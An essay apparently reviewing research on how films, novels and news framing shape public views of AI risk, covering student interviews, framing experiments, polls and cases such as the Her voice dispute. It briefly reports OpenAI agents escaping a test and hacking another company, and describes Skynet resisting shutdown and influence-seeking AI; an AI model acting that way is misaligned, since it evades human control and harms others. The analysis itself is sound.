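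About half of the AIs in films are not villains, but a likeable machine does not show audiences what a good society would look like. *WALL-E* is the best example. In Nader and colleagues' survey, people called its portrayal of AI positive more often than that of any other title, and Riek and colleagues linked the film with better attitudes to robots. Yet a student in Budapest used it to illustrate a bad future, in which machines do everything and people sit at home feeling useless.

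Films may not be the whole cause of the gap. A disaster is easier to describe than a good society, because a single event can ruin everything, whereas a good society needs working hospitals, schools, courts and much else. One student pointed out that a future in which everyone is happy offers less drama, which would make it harder for anyone to imagine, including filmmakers. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask people to describe good and bad futures for something few films cover, such as water supply. If the gap were just as wide, films would be an unlikely cause.

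Vicsek and Pinter argue that people who cannot describe a future they want will find it harder to discuss what AI should be for or to demand it. One student similarly said that without good futures to aim for, people would just keep adapting to whatever technology arrived. The interviews do not show that people with vivid hopes are more politically active, so this remains an argument rather than a finding. One remedy Vicsek and Pinter favour is backcasting, in which a group agrees on a future it wants and then works backwards to the steps that would lead there.

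Sympathetic stories about superintelligence could help fill the gap, as admirers of Banks's Culture novels hope. A vivid picture of a good future would help a student say what she wanted, but it would not help her judge whether that future was likely.

### Films as shorthand

About a third of the students used films in place of an explanation, assuming that the interviewer would know the film and fill in the rest. When asked for a bad future, one just answered, "Like the Matrix!" Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without being prompted.

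The students rarely meant these references as predictions. Only two thought science fiction highly realistic, and six thought it completely unrealistic. Most of the others believed it exaggerated real problems. They expected milder versions of what happens in films, and thought the extreme versions were 100 or 200 years away. One said that *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner* were the first things she thought of, but that on reflection she did not expect anything like them to happen.

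This agrees with earlier British research by Jenny Kitzinger, as Vicsek and Pinter describe it. In a 2010 publication about biotechnology, she argued that many people interpret science fiction critically. Most did not treat films as a simple guide to what was likely to happen, and a frightening film did not necessarily make them more negative about the technology. In an earlier study with Hughes, she found that people in discussion groups used fiction more as a metaphor or illustration than as a source of facts.

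Dorfling (2020) reached a similar conclusion in a South African thesis, *Portrayals and Perceptions of Cinematic Artificial Intelligence*. Dorfling questioned viewers of *I, Robot*, in which most of the robots turn on people, and *Chappie*, about a childlike police robot. Viewers' attitudes changed immediately after watching, but only briefly. The films had little effect on their fears and expectations, because viewers mainly used them to visualise ideas about AI that they had formed elsewhere.

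Vicsek and Pinter accept that audiences are critical but think this account is incomplete, because the students could reject a robot uprising as a forecast and still have no equally vivid alternative. A film can therefore influence which futures people imagine even if it does not change which ones they expect. This distinction matters for the 2026 polls, in which people usually rated the danger of a catastrophe without describing the future they would prefer.

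People can pick up a film's ideas without seeing it. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Others knew about machine takeovers from friends or internet jokes. Surveys that compare viewers with non-viewers could therefore find no difference even if *The Terminator* had influenced both groups.

People are also unreliable judges of how much fiction has influenced them. Eight of the Budapest students said that science fiction had not affected their views, but seven of those eight had brought it up themselves. *A Survey of Beliefs and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Santos, Silva and colleagues, 2023) asked 121 people directly, and 113 said that science fiction had influenced their views of AI at least slightly, though only 16 called the influence extreme. The survey recruited partly through online science fiction forums, and 41 of the respondents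 had doctorates, so the result may not apply to the general public. The survey also did not show whether the influence made people more hopeful or more afraid.

A film can influence viewers in the opposite direction to its apparent message. A few of the Budapest students had become more positive about AI because they were tired of evil machines. Vicsek and Pinter call this a boomerang effect, and it leads them to warn that people may dismiss a real danger because it resembles a film plot. Hawking and colleagues had the same fear about *Transcendence*. A sympathetic portrayal might also backfire if viewers who found Samantha too good to be true became more suspicious of real AI, but the interviews include no such case.

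Students in the second round relied less on science fiction, because many had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney and could talk about that instead. They brought up misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions more often. Students in the first round had often assumed that AI could not be creative, but hardly anyone in the second did. After using a chatbot, some students saw that films exaggerate, while others wondered what would follow if a machine could already talk so fluently.

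The sixty students were not a representative sample of Hungary or the world. They were young and educated, and Vicsek and Pinter cite a 2017 study by Liang and Lee as evidence that such people may be less afraid of AI than others. The two rounds also involved different students, so some of the change between them could be due to who took part. The last interviews took place in February 2025, well before OpenAI's agents escaped a test and attacked another company. Students who had read about that attack might be less inclined to say that a machine outside human control is two centuries away.

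## Experiments and studies on news framing

Most people learn what real AI systems are doing from the news, and journalists choose what to emphasise. A report on a medical AI system can focus on earlier diagnoses or on the consequences of its errors. Communication researchers call this emphasis a frame, meaning a central idea that defines what an issue is about for an audience. In a framing experiment, they randomly assign people to read different versions of a text, usually with a control group that reads none of them, and then ask everyone the same questions.

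These experiments are more directly about AI risk than the film experiments. Some researchers asked participants whether AI could cause a catastrophe, and several asked about developing or regulating AI, whereas the students who watched *Robot & Frank* answered questions about care robots. The samples are also much larger, because an article takes two minutes to read.

### Articles about benefits and risks

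In May 2024, researchers gave about 1,700 US adults one of two invented news articles, each a little over 400 words long. One, "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All", described more accurate diagnoses, more efficient work, safer public places and lessons tailored to each pupil. The other covered the same topics but warned, for example, that students might no longer learn to write. A control group of 1,330 people read only a short definition of AI. The table shows the change each article produced relative to the control group, in points on a seven-point scale.

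| Opinion | Benefit article | Risk article |
|---|---|---|
| AI will improve jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| The benefits of AI outweigh the risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | Not significant | +0.21 |
| Scientists should understand future problems before releasing more AI | Not significant | +0.31 |
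| Science can overcome almost any problem | Not significant | −0.22 |

The published p-values and group sizes imply that support for development had a standard deviation of about 1.75 points. The benefit article therefore raised support by about 0.14 standard deviations, and the risk article lowered it by about 0.38. If half the public initially supported development, shifts of this size would raise that share to about 56% or lower it to about 35%.

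Two details make these figures less certain. The researchers report identical numbers for the second and third rows, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. They also removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article, so the groups may differ slightly in the kinds of people they include. Comparing the two article groups largely avoids this problem, and the gap between them is large, at 0.91 points, or about half a standard deviation.

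The risk article dealt mostly with nearer harms such as surveillance and medical errors, and none of the questions covered machines escaping human control. The experiment shows that a short text can change support for AI development, but not that it can change how likely people think a catastrophe is.

An earlier experiment did include a question about catastrophe but found almost no effects. For a master's thesis, *From Skynet to Siri*, Obozintsev (2018) gave 176 students a newspaper article about software that reads people's emotions. She edited it to include a "social progress" frame, a "Pandora's box" frame in which the technology causes unforeseen trouble, both frames, or neither. The frames did not significantly change how worried students were that AI could threaten humanity's existence. This is not surprising, because an article about insurers spying on customers' moods gives readers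 little reason to change their minds about that risk.

Obozintsev's only significant result was that students felt more hopeful and enthusiastic after reading both frames together. But she ran about 36 tests, enough to produce one or two significant results by chance alone. With about 88 students on each side of a comparison, she could reliably detect only effects of about 0.42 standard deviations or more. She would probably have missed an effect as small as the 2024 benefit article's (0.14), and would have had about a 70% chance of detecting one as large as the risk article's (0.38).

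### Headlines about the end of humanity

Some critics of the AI risk debate argue that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and false information. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Each treatment group read five headlines and opening lines about one topic (catastrophe, present harms or benefits), and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

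The table gives the effect of the catastrophe headlines, in points on the scale shown. An asterisk marks results that remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 predictions in advance, so without the correction about three would look significant by chance even if headlines had no effect.

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
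|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing a catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability of causing present harms (1–5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Impact of present harms if they occur (1–10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of present harms within ten years (1–10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |

The headlines led people to rate AI about a quarter of a point more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently make present harms seem less serious. The only sign that they distracted people from present harms was the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051) and did not recur in the larger third experiment.

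This is the most direct evidence so far that a text can change beliefs about AI risk, but the capability question is ambiguous. Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" something, and a person may believe that AI could destroy humanity without expecting it to. They recognised that the question might combine several judgements, so they later asked about likelihood and impact separately. Their article does not report whether the headlines changed how likely people thought a catastrophe was.

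Participants also rated the impact of a catastrophe, if one happened, about the same as that of present harms or AI's benefits. This is strange if they took the idea literally, since hardly anything could matter more than the end of humanity. They may have already scored bias and misinformation so high that the scale had little room left, or extinction may have seemed too abstract to have consequences.

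Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for groups that try to influence AI policy, argue that warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public action. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and cannot picture themselves in the story. They recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead, and say that their own message tests support this. But a message about jobs might move people to act without changing what they believe about superintelligence.

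### The tone of AI news

A frame can influence only the people who encounter it, so it matters how often journalists use each one. American journalists cover AI more negatively than journalists in several other regions, but they also cover other subjects negatively. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) collected 8,924 articles about AI that 12 English-language news organisations published between January 2022 and September 2024. They used two language models to judge each article's tone and state its moral, the lesson a reader might draw from it.

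About 33% of North American articles on AI were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in China, India and the Middle East. But about 41% of North American comparison articles, which were not mainly about AI, were also negative. North American articles on AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral, and this gap fell to 5.0 points when Piper and Pearman compared articles of similar tone. This adjustment may remove too much of the gap, because a journalist who is worried about AI will write a more negative article.

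The comparison articles came from the same search for "AI" or "artificial intelligence", so they are not a random sample of the news. English-language papers in China or the Middle East may also differ from what most people there read. Cautionary morals included warnings about ethics, regulation and harm of any kind, so the study can't show how often journalists warned that AI might escape human control.

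News coverage of AI has become more critical over time. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review, describes an analysis of the *New York Times* from 1986 to 2016 which found that articles went from mostly optimistic to more critical. It also describes a 2024 study which found that Chinese state-aligned media emphasised national pride and hardly mentioned risks. Piper and Pearman cite newer research that found growing negativity, but the articles they studied themselves end two years before the incidents of 2026.

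Where people get their news may matter less for AI than for other scientific subjects. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) found that Americans' media habits and political ideology predicted their views of climate science much better than their views of AI. People who follow technology news pick up more than one view of AI. Brewer and colleagues found them more likely to mention both progress and Pandora's box.

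### The Terminator in news stories

Journalists sometimes use films to explain AI, though perhaps less often than people think. Obozintsev also analysed 64 stories published by three American newspapers and CNN between 2007 and 2017. Forty-three (67%) presented AI as social progress and 21 (33%) as a Pandora's box, with some doing both. Only nine referred to a fictional AI. *The Terminator* came up four times and HAL from *2001* three times, while *Her* got only a brief mention.

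Reporters mostly used the Terminator to discuss autonomous weapons. In 2016, for example, the *New York Times* used the phrase "The Terminator Conundrum" to describe the military's debate over how much independence to give such weapons. HAL appeared in stories about machines that sound or think like people. Fictional AIs appeared in five of the 21 Pandora's box stories (24%) and four of the other 43 (9%). This suggests journalists turn to films to convey danger, but the sample is so small that the difference could easily be due to chance. Obozintsev's two coders agreed about the Pandora's box frame in more than 80% of the stories they both read, but much of that agreement may also have been due to chance.

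Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested how statements about AI and images of it affect support for the technology. The experiment was part of the March 2020 survey of 1,936 US adults that Brewer and colleagues also analysed. Participants read a sentence stating that AI could improve lives and solve many problems, a sentence stating that it could disrupt lives and even end humanity, both sentences, or neither. They also saw pictures of Amazon's and Apple's virtual assistants, pictures of two friendly-looking real robots, pictures of the Terminator, the Skynet logo and Ultron (the villain of an *Avengers* film), or no pictures. Everyone then answered the survey's three questions about support for AI, which give a score from 0 to 4.

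Pictures alone, including those of film villains such as the Terminator, made no significant difference to support for AI, but the effect of a sentence depended on the picture beside it. Support was highest (2.70) among people who read the hopeful sentence and saw the virtual assistants, and lowest (2.22) among those who read the alarming sentence and saw the film villains. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people did not know what to conclude from a picture until they read a sentence with a similar meaning.

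The gap of 0.48 points exaggerates the effect because it compares the highest and lowest of 16 groups of about 120 people each. Even if neither pictures nor sentences had any influence, the highest and lowest groups would typically differ by about 0.3 points. But the result is more convincing than those two figures suggest, because the two extremes were the combinations in which picture and sentence agreed most closely.

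This experiment tested only hostile film characters, so it can't show whether a picture of WALL-E or the operating system Samantha would make a hopeful article more persuasive. It suggests that a film's influence on news readers depends on the accompanying article. Journalists can also draw attention away from film-like machines by the way they define AI. In tests for FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the two most effective definitions helped people understand that AI detects patterns in data and made them think less about AI as a conscious being.

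### Whether bad news has more influence than good news

In the May 2024 experiment, the risk article changed opinions two to three times as much as the benefit article. This may be because people give more weight to possible losses than to possible gains, or because the researchers happened to write a stronger case against AI than for it. An experiment with only one article on each side cannot rule out the second explanation.

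Other experiments do not show a consistent imbalance. In Bingaman and colleagues' survey, the hopeful sentence raised average support from 2.50 to 2.59 and the alarming one lowered it to 2.41. The two changes were equal in size, and neither was significant by itself. The gap between the hopeful and alarming results was significant, at 0.17 standard deviations, about a third of the gap produced by the two 2024 articles. A full article may persuade more than a sentence because it gives readers specific reasons, although the two teams also questioned different people in different years.

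The 2024 benefit article did not affect views on regulation, but in an online experiment about AI's effect on the environment, positive messages reduced support for regulation and negative ones increased it. The subject may explain the difference. People who read that AI will improve diagnoses can still want the government to supervise hospitals, but reading that AI is good for the environment removes the main reason for environmental rules on it.

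None of these experimenters reported questioning readers again days or weeks later, so nobody knows how long the effects last. Outside an experiment, people also read both kinds of article. Average support among those who read both of Bingaman and colleagues' sentences was 2.55, not significantly different from that of any other group. If that is typical, an article's influence may shrink as soon as its reader reads an opposing one.

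### Public opinion after real incidents

Public opinion of AI became more negative in 2026, but much of the change came before OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test and hacked another company in July. The incident resembled the plot of a film about dangerous AI, and one might have expected it to change opinion more than any invented article could.

Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported in March on a Quinnipiac poll in which 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) also found that concern had grown, based on a survey in the last week of June. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reported on a Gallup and Bentley University poll in which nearly four in ten adults believed that AI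 does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier.

The change in the weeks after the attack was small by comparison. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August, according to The Straits Times. If the August sample was about the same size, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 12% of the time. The August poll also came after the attack, so it does not measure earlier opinion. Between the two polls, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that AI might wipe out humanity, and industry leaders called for a slowdown.

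Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who felt angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. This trend is also hard to interpret, because nearly all of that period came before the attack. Many people may be angry about AI's effect on jobs instead. Pew linked young adults' growing concern to fear of losing jobs, and CBS News found that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways.

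These polls therefore don't show how much the attack changed opinion. A polling firm that was already running a survey when such news broke could learn more by comparing people interviewed just before with people interviewed just after. The survey would need to ask how likely AI is to escape human control, because general questions about harm also pick up worries about jobs and schools.

### What carries over to films and novels

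Articles make explicit claims, which most people read as true. Readers of the benefit article knew they were supposed to conclude that AI would improve their lives. Jonze makes no claim about AI in *Her*, so viewers decide for themselves whether Samantha is a promise or a warning. Their different conclusions may partly cancel out when averaged.

Knowing that a story is invented may be a smaller obstacle, since Green and Brock found that labelling a story as fiction made little difference to readers' beliefs, at least when the story was realistic. Films also have advantages over articles. A viewer spends two hours with *Her* but about two minutes with an article, and she can identify with Theodore, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues think people cannot see themselves in a warning about extinction. But a film's effect should not be estimated by multiplying an article's effect by the film's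 length, since most of *Her* concerns loneliness, jealousy and divorce, and a viewer may remember it as a film about love.

The framing experiments offer some evidence for the fear that appealing stories make people complacent, because a favourable article increased support for developing AI. But the article did not reduce support for regulation, and it described better hospitals and schools that people would still control. None of these researchers asked anyone to read about a kind superintelligence that runs the world, and readers could react quite differently to a future like the one in Banks's Culture novels. Some might be reassured, and others alarmed that humans were no longer in charge.

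## Cases in which people acted on a story or commissioned one

A film that barely changes average opinion could still matter a lot if one of its viewers runs an AI company or a government. Some powerful people have named a film or novel that impressed them, and campaigners have sponsored stories hoping to impress many more people. Most surveys and experiments record only what people say, but these cases involve actions. However, the cases have no control group, so nobody can tell what the same person would have done without the story.

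### Her and the voice called Sky

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said more plainly than most developers that a film influenced his company. In September 2023 Marc Benioff, the head of the software firm Salesforce, asked him for his favourite film featuring AI, and he chose *Her*. In Salesforce's edited version of their conversation, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he calls the idea of using a computer by talking to it "incredibly prophetic". Film Stories' *Her* quotes a fuller version, where he adds that the film had "more than a little bit inspired us".

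OpenAI gave ChatGPT a set of voices in the same month (Fortune, 2024). Many listeners later thought one of them, a female voice called Sky, sounded like Scarlett Johansson's Samantha. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), which the company published to answer Johansson's complaint.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 May 2023 | A casting agency working for OpenAI advertises for voice actors |
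| June and July 2023 | Five actors, including Sky's, record in San Francisco |
| 11 September 2023 | Altman asks Johansson to become a sixth voice; she declines a week later |
| 25 September 2023 | OpenAI releases the five voices |
| 10 May 2024 | Altman asks Johansson's team whether she would reconsider |
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI presents a new model, GPT-4o; Altman posts the single word "her" |
| 19 May 2024 | OpenAI stops using Sky |

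Johansson wrote in a public statement that she was shocked by how similar Sky's voice was to hers. She wrote that Altman had told her that her voice would comfort people and help them feel at ease with the changes AI was bringing. Altman replied that OpenAI had never intended Sky to resemble her and had cast Sky's actor before anyone approached Johansson.

The Washington Post's *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show* largely supports his reply. The casting flier asked for voices that were "warm, engaging (and) charismatic" and did not mention Johansson. The agent of the actor who voiced Sky said that OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or *Her*, and the actor's natural voice sounded identical to Sky in brief test recordings. But the documents came from OpenAI, and the agent was protecting a client. Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property lawyer, told the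 newspaper that OpenAI would still have to explain why Altman went back to Johansson just before the launch.

Researchers at Arizona State University compared Sky with about 600 professional actresses for NPR's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024). Johansson's voice was closer to Sky than 98% of the others, and about a dozen actresses sounded at least as similar. The researchers' models often rated Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell closer than Johansson. The comparison cannot show whether OpenAI intended the resemblance, because a company that asks for a warm, charismatic voice may get one like Johansson's by accident. OpenAI said that Altman had not followed the casting closely and had left the decision to Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer. NPR could not establish whether he had privately suggested Johansson as a model for the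 voice.

Altman has said himself that *Her* influenced him, so the evidence for that is much stronger than the evidence that OpenAI copied Johansson's voice. But he might have built the same product without the film. Apple had sold a talking assistant, Siri, since 2011, two years before *Her* came out, and Jonze had used an early chatbot before he wrote the script. The Conversation calls this two-way influence between film-makers and engineers a "sci-fi feedback loop".

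The film may have influenced how OpenAI described its goal more than which goal it chose. Karen Hao, a journalist who has written about the company, told an interviewer that artificial general intelligence has no agreed definition, so its developers use popular culture to describe what it would be like. The students in Budapest used *The Matrix* similarly when they had to describe a bad future.

OpenAI also left out parts of *Her*. It hired a film director to help develop ChatGPT's personality, and together they prepared an answer for users who asked it to be their girlfriend, in which ChatGPT would call itself "a cheerleader not a participant" in romantic matters. Film Stories argues that Altman overlooks the film's sadder side, such as the crowds of people who talk only to their earpieces. Theodore also cannot tell whether Samantha loves him or is only programmed to please him.

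Johansson reported that Altman made her the offer because he thought people who knew her voice would feel more comfortable with AI. This reasoning is close to the theory of parasocial contact, but nobody seems to have tested whether Sky made users more trusting. Much of the public took Johansson's side, and the publicity was bad for OpenAI. Even if the voice had worked as Altman hoped and made people comfortable with a chatbot, it might not have changed their views on whether advanced AI could escape control.

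Fortune (2023) asked several other AI executives for their favourite film about AI, and *Her* came top. Luis Ceze, who ran the AI company OctoML, praised it for showing conversation so natural that it led to an emotional connection. People who sell conversational software have an obvious reason to enjoy a film in which it works well, so their liking for *Her* may be a result of their work more than an influence on it.

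### Developers who admire the Culture

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, has praised Iain M. Banks's Culture novels for years. In 2018 he called himself "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks", Carroll recounts in *Elon Musk Just Doesn't Understand the Sci-Fi Visions of Iain M. Banks*. He also named SpaceX's drone ships after spacecraft in the novels, including *Just Read the Instructions*. In November 2023 he told the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that the books were "by far, the best envisioning of an AI future", according to a transcript in Skeptic.

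Musk admires the machine-run society in Banks's Culture novels, but he still worries about real AI. In the same conversation he compared AI to a genie that grants unlimited wishes, and said that stories about genies usually end badly. He said the chance of AI going wrong was above zero and wanted governments to act as referees. VICE had earlier pointed out that the AI in charge of the Culture looks a lot like the AI he had warned about. He may want the world Banks described without trusting the machines real companies will build.

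Any further influence the novels had on Musk is hard to establish. Naming a ship after a book shows little more than fondness for it. The Culture has no money, which makes it an odd model for a billionaire, and Carroll quotes a critic at *The Guardian* who asked whether Musk had read the books. Musk has also credited Douglas Adams and Isaac Asimov with shaping his outlook, so Banks's influence would be difficult to separate from theirs.

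Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, used the Culture to support an argument in "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024), a 14,000-word essay on how AI could improve health, prosperity and government. In the conclusion, quoted in *GSV Hopelessly Optimistic But Still Right* (2024), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, he argues that the Culture's values win because they consist of countless small moral choices that draw people onto the same side. He is praising fairness and cooperation, which readers can admire whatever they think of the Minds. The passage does not show that he got the idea from Banks, since people often look for a literary example after forming an opinion.

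### Reagan, Biden and hostile machines

Ronald Reagan is the most famous official who acted after seeing a film about a dangerous machine. In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war, because the AI that runs it does not distinguish a game from a real war. The novelist Max Harms recounts that Reagan saw the film that summer and ordered a national security review, and that the reviewers told him the problem was much worse than he thought. The Department of Defense then changed its computer security policies, and the first federal directives and laws against malicious hacking followed.

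If this account is accurate, *WarGames* probably sped up the decision. The reviewers' answer suggests that specialists already knew about the weakness and might have persuaded the president later without the film. Reagan worried about hackers, and the new rules were aimed only at them, although the film is just as much about the folly of letting a machine control nuclear weapons.

Reagan also took an unexpected lesson from *The Day the Earth Stood Still*. In the film, robots keep the peace by punishing aggression, but he evidently remembered the visitors from space instead. According to Harms, Reagan repeatedly told Colin Powell, a senior adviser, that the United States and the Soviet Union would make peace if aliens invaded. He said the same to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

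The evidence about Joe Biden is weaker. Harms writes that Biden "reportedly" grew concerned about AI after watching *Mission: Impossible*. The film, *Dead Reckoning*, came out in July 2023 and has an AI called the Entity as its villain. Biden signed an executive order on AI safety that October, but any president would probably have had to form an AI policy that year. ChatGPT had been in use for eight months when the film opened, and AI had been in the news almost daily.

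Harms is not a neutral source for either story. He published both in an essay arguing that fiction changes minds, on the day his own novel about AI came out. He acknowledges that some of the connections may be coincidences. For example, Reagan once starred in a spy film with a weapon similar to the one in his missile defence programme, but he may have backed the programme on its merits.

### The films that changed nothing

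A list of famous cases is weak evidence of how often films influence people in power. People repeat stories about films that changed national policy, but they rarely record or repeat cases in which a president watched a film and then forgot it.

Coincidence alone would produce some good anecdotes. Suppose that a president watches 400 films in office, and that each has a 1% chance of resembling, by pure accident, some decision he takes soon afterwards. The chance of at least one match is:

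1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

Personal testimony has a similar gap. Harms reports that several researchers who work on AI risk credit *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan fiction novel by Eliezer Yudkowsky, with getting them involved. A reader added that at a 2014 reunion of people interested in better reasoning, about half said they were there because of it. That share doesn't show how many of the novel's readers became involved, because it counts only people who came to the reunion. If 50 people came because of the novel and 100,000 had read it (both numbers are invented), that would be one reader in 2,000.

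Even one recruit in 2,000 can be important, and people's accounts of what influenced them are sometimes specific enough to be credible. The physicist Leo Szilard read H. G. Wells's *The World Set Free*, which describes atomic bombs, before he worked on nuclear physics. He said the novel made a great impression on him, but that he regarded it only as fiction. He remembered it in 1933, when Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of harnessing nuclear power and Szilard set out to prove him wrong. The novel had given him an idea he could use once he had the knowledge and a reason. A questionnaire given to him straight after he read it might have found no effect.

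### Contests for hopeful stories

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a pause in advanced AI, also sponsors hopeful fiction about AI. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures program, argues in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that people can't reduce risks or steer towards a good future unless they can imagine them. The Institute wants the fiction to fill the imagination gap that Vicsek and Pinter found among students.

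Teams in the Institute's Worldbuilding Competition describe futures with friendly AI. In one, a central AI distributes goods fairly, a role close to that of Asimov's Machines, and it raises the same question of who could correct it. In another, AI programs involved in government argue for peace. The Institute also helped to set up the Blue Sky Scriptwriting Contest for television scripts in which AI treats people fairly. The first winning script is set in a town where AI serves everyone equally. Although the contest rewarded optimism, the writer apparently still needed a crime to drive the plot, a rare murder that shakes the residents.

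Scientific American describes the entries and the Institute's plans but reports no measurement of their effect on audiences. A prize-winning script may never be produced, and the people most influenced by a worldbuilding contest are probably the ones who enter it. The magazine cites the survey by Nader and colleagues to support its claim that entertainment strongly shapes perceptions of AI, but that survey could not establish whether people watched the films before or after forming their beliefs.

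Sponsors can want hopeful stories for different reasons. A campaign group may want the public to demand something better than what companies are building. Google, which runs a film programme called AI on Screen, also sells AI products, so it has a commercial reason to prefer stories that make AI appealing. An audience may not be able to tell from a film why its sponsor funded it.

Another motive concerns AI models rather than audiences. Developers train the models on text that includes fiction, and some people worry that a model could learn to behave like the treacherous machines in it. Scientific American mentions a related finding by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that people who expected a chatbot to be manipulative tended to bring out that behaviour in it.

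### A documentary and a proposed blockbuster

Other campaigners prefer to alarm people. *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary about the prospects for AI, opened in American cinemas on 26 March 2026. A week earlier, Bensinger and Beckeck (2026), in *“The AI Doc” is coming out March 26*, urged readers of the LessWrong forum to buy tickets for the opening weekend and persuade friends and family to do the same. They were writing on behalf of staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of human extinction. The film-makers had interviewed two of its staff, but MIRI had no part in the production.

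Bensinger and Beckeck reasoned that a strong opening would lead more cinemas to show the film and keep it running longer, so that it would reach policymakers and the wider public. The same community had already helped put MIRI's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on the *New York Times* bestseller list. This is a sensible way to promote a film, but it makes ticket sales a poor measure of persuasion because some buyers already agreed with the message.

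No before-and-after survey of the film's audience seems to exist. National polls are only a very rough check. The share of Americans who thought AI was developing too fast was almost the same in October as in February, before the film opened. But if only a small part of the population saw the film, it might have changed most viewers' minds without moving that share.

Some people worried about AI also want donors to finance a fictional blockbuster. The film would begin in a world like the present and escalate until AI destroys humanity without anyone intending it. They argue that years of essays by experts have failed to slow development, and that most people cannot picture rapid change until they see it happen to somebody like themselves. Harms makes a similar point about attention. He has met people with no technical background who read all of *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the near future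 of AI, but would never have finished a technical paper half as long.

Supporters of a blockbuster about superintelligence often cite *The Day After* (1983), a television film about nuclear war that about 100 million Americans watched. The comparison offers limited encouragement because viewers in 1983 already knew that nuclear weapons existed, had seen pictures of Hiroshima and could name the country that might attack them. A film about superintelligence would first have to convince its audience that such a machine was possible, and a spectacular ending could make that harder.

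Harms also warns that nearly everything that makes fiction persuasive works equally well for false ideas. He once told an important stranger at a party that the Disney corporation does not own Disney World. He had read this in a science-fiction novel and later remembered it as fact.

### Whether to mention the Terminator

People who think AI could destroy humanity disagree about whether to admit that this sounds like *The Terminator*. For years, most of their best-known speakers have denied the likeness. Yudkowsky complained in 2018 about journalists who put a picture of the robot on every article about the subject. Javorsky remembers the same thing happening to the Future of Life Institute. The journalist Kelsey Piper said in 2021 that films in which robots come to loathe humanity had damaged work on AI risk, because people who think of those films find the idea ridiculous.

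The best reason to keep a distance from the comparison is that it gives people the wrong warning signs. Someone who expects hatred and gun-carrying robots may feel safe with a polite system that controls a company's computers. They may also dismiss the risk altogether because it resembles a film plot, as Vicsek and Pinter warned. The disaster could also happen differently than in the film. The researcher Paul Christiano has described a future in which people gradually come to depend on AI systems that seek influence, until the systems fail and nobody can take back control.

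skluug, a pseudonymous contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks that this denial is a mistake. On this view the film and the real worry rest on the same two ideas, that people may build an AI more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals. The usual complaint about hatred also gets the plot wrong. In *The Terminator*, the military network Skynet decides to exterminate people because it sees them as a threat. In the sequel, it fights back when its operators panic and try to switch it off. Neither film mentions hatred as a motive, and Skynet's behaviour is a fair example of instrumental convergence.

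skluug concedes that the time travel is absurd and that Skynet is not very clever for a superintelligence, since humans have a fair chance of beating it. A more accurate answer might therefore be that the real danger is worse than the film. The essay's strongest argument concerns honesty. A speaker who denies any likeness to *The Terminator* and then describes machines that wipe out humanity will leave listeners wondering whether they have misunderstood or whether the speaker is hiding something.

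Existing experiments suggest that the comparison may matter less than either side thinks. Neither Bingaman and colleagues' pictures of film villains nor the phrase "killer robots" in Young and Carpenter's survey significantly changed overall attitudes on its own. Neither team asked about the chance of a catastrophe, but a researcher could do so cheaply. She could give three groups the same article about AI risk, adding a sentence that accepts the comparison to one version and a sentence that rejects it to another, and leaving the film out of the third. She could then ask each group how likely they thought a catastrophe was and how seriously they took the author.

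### Hope or fear

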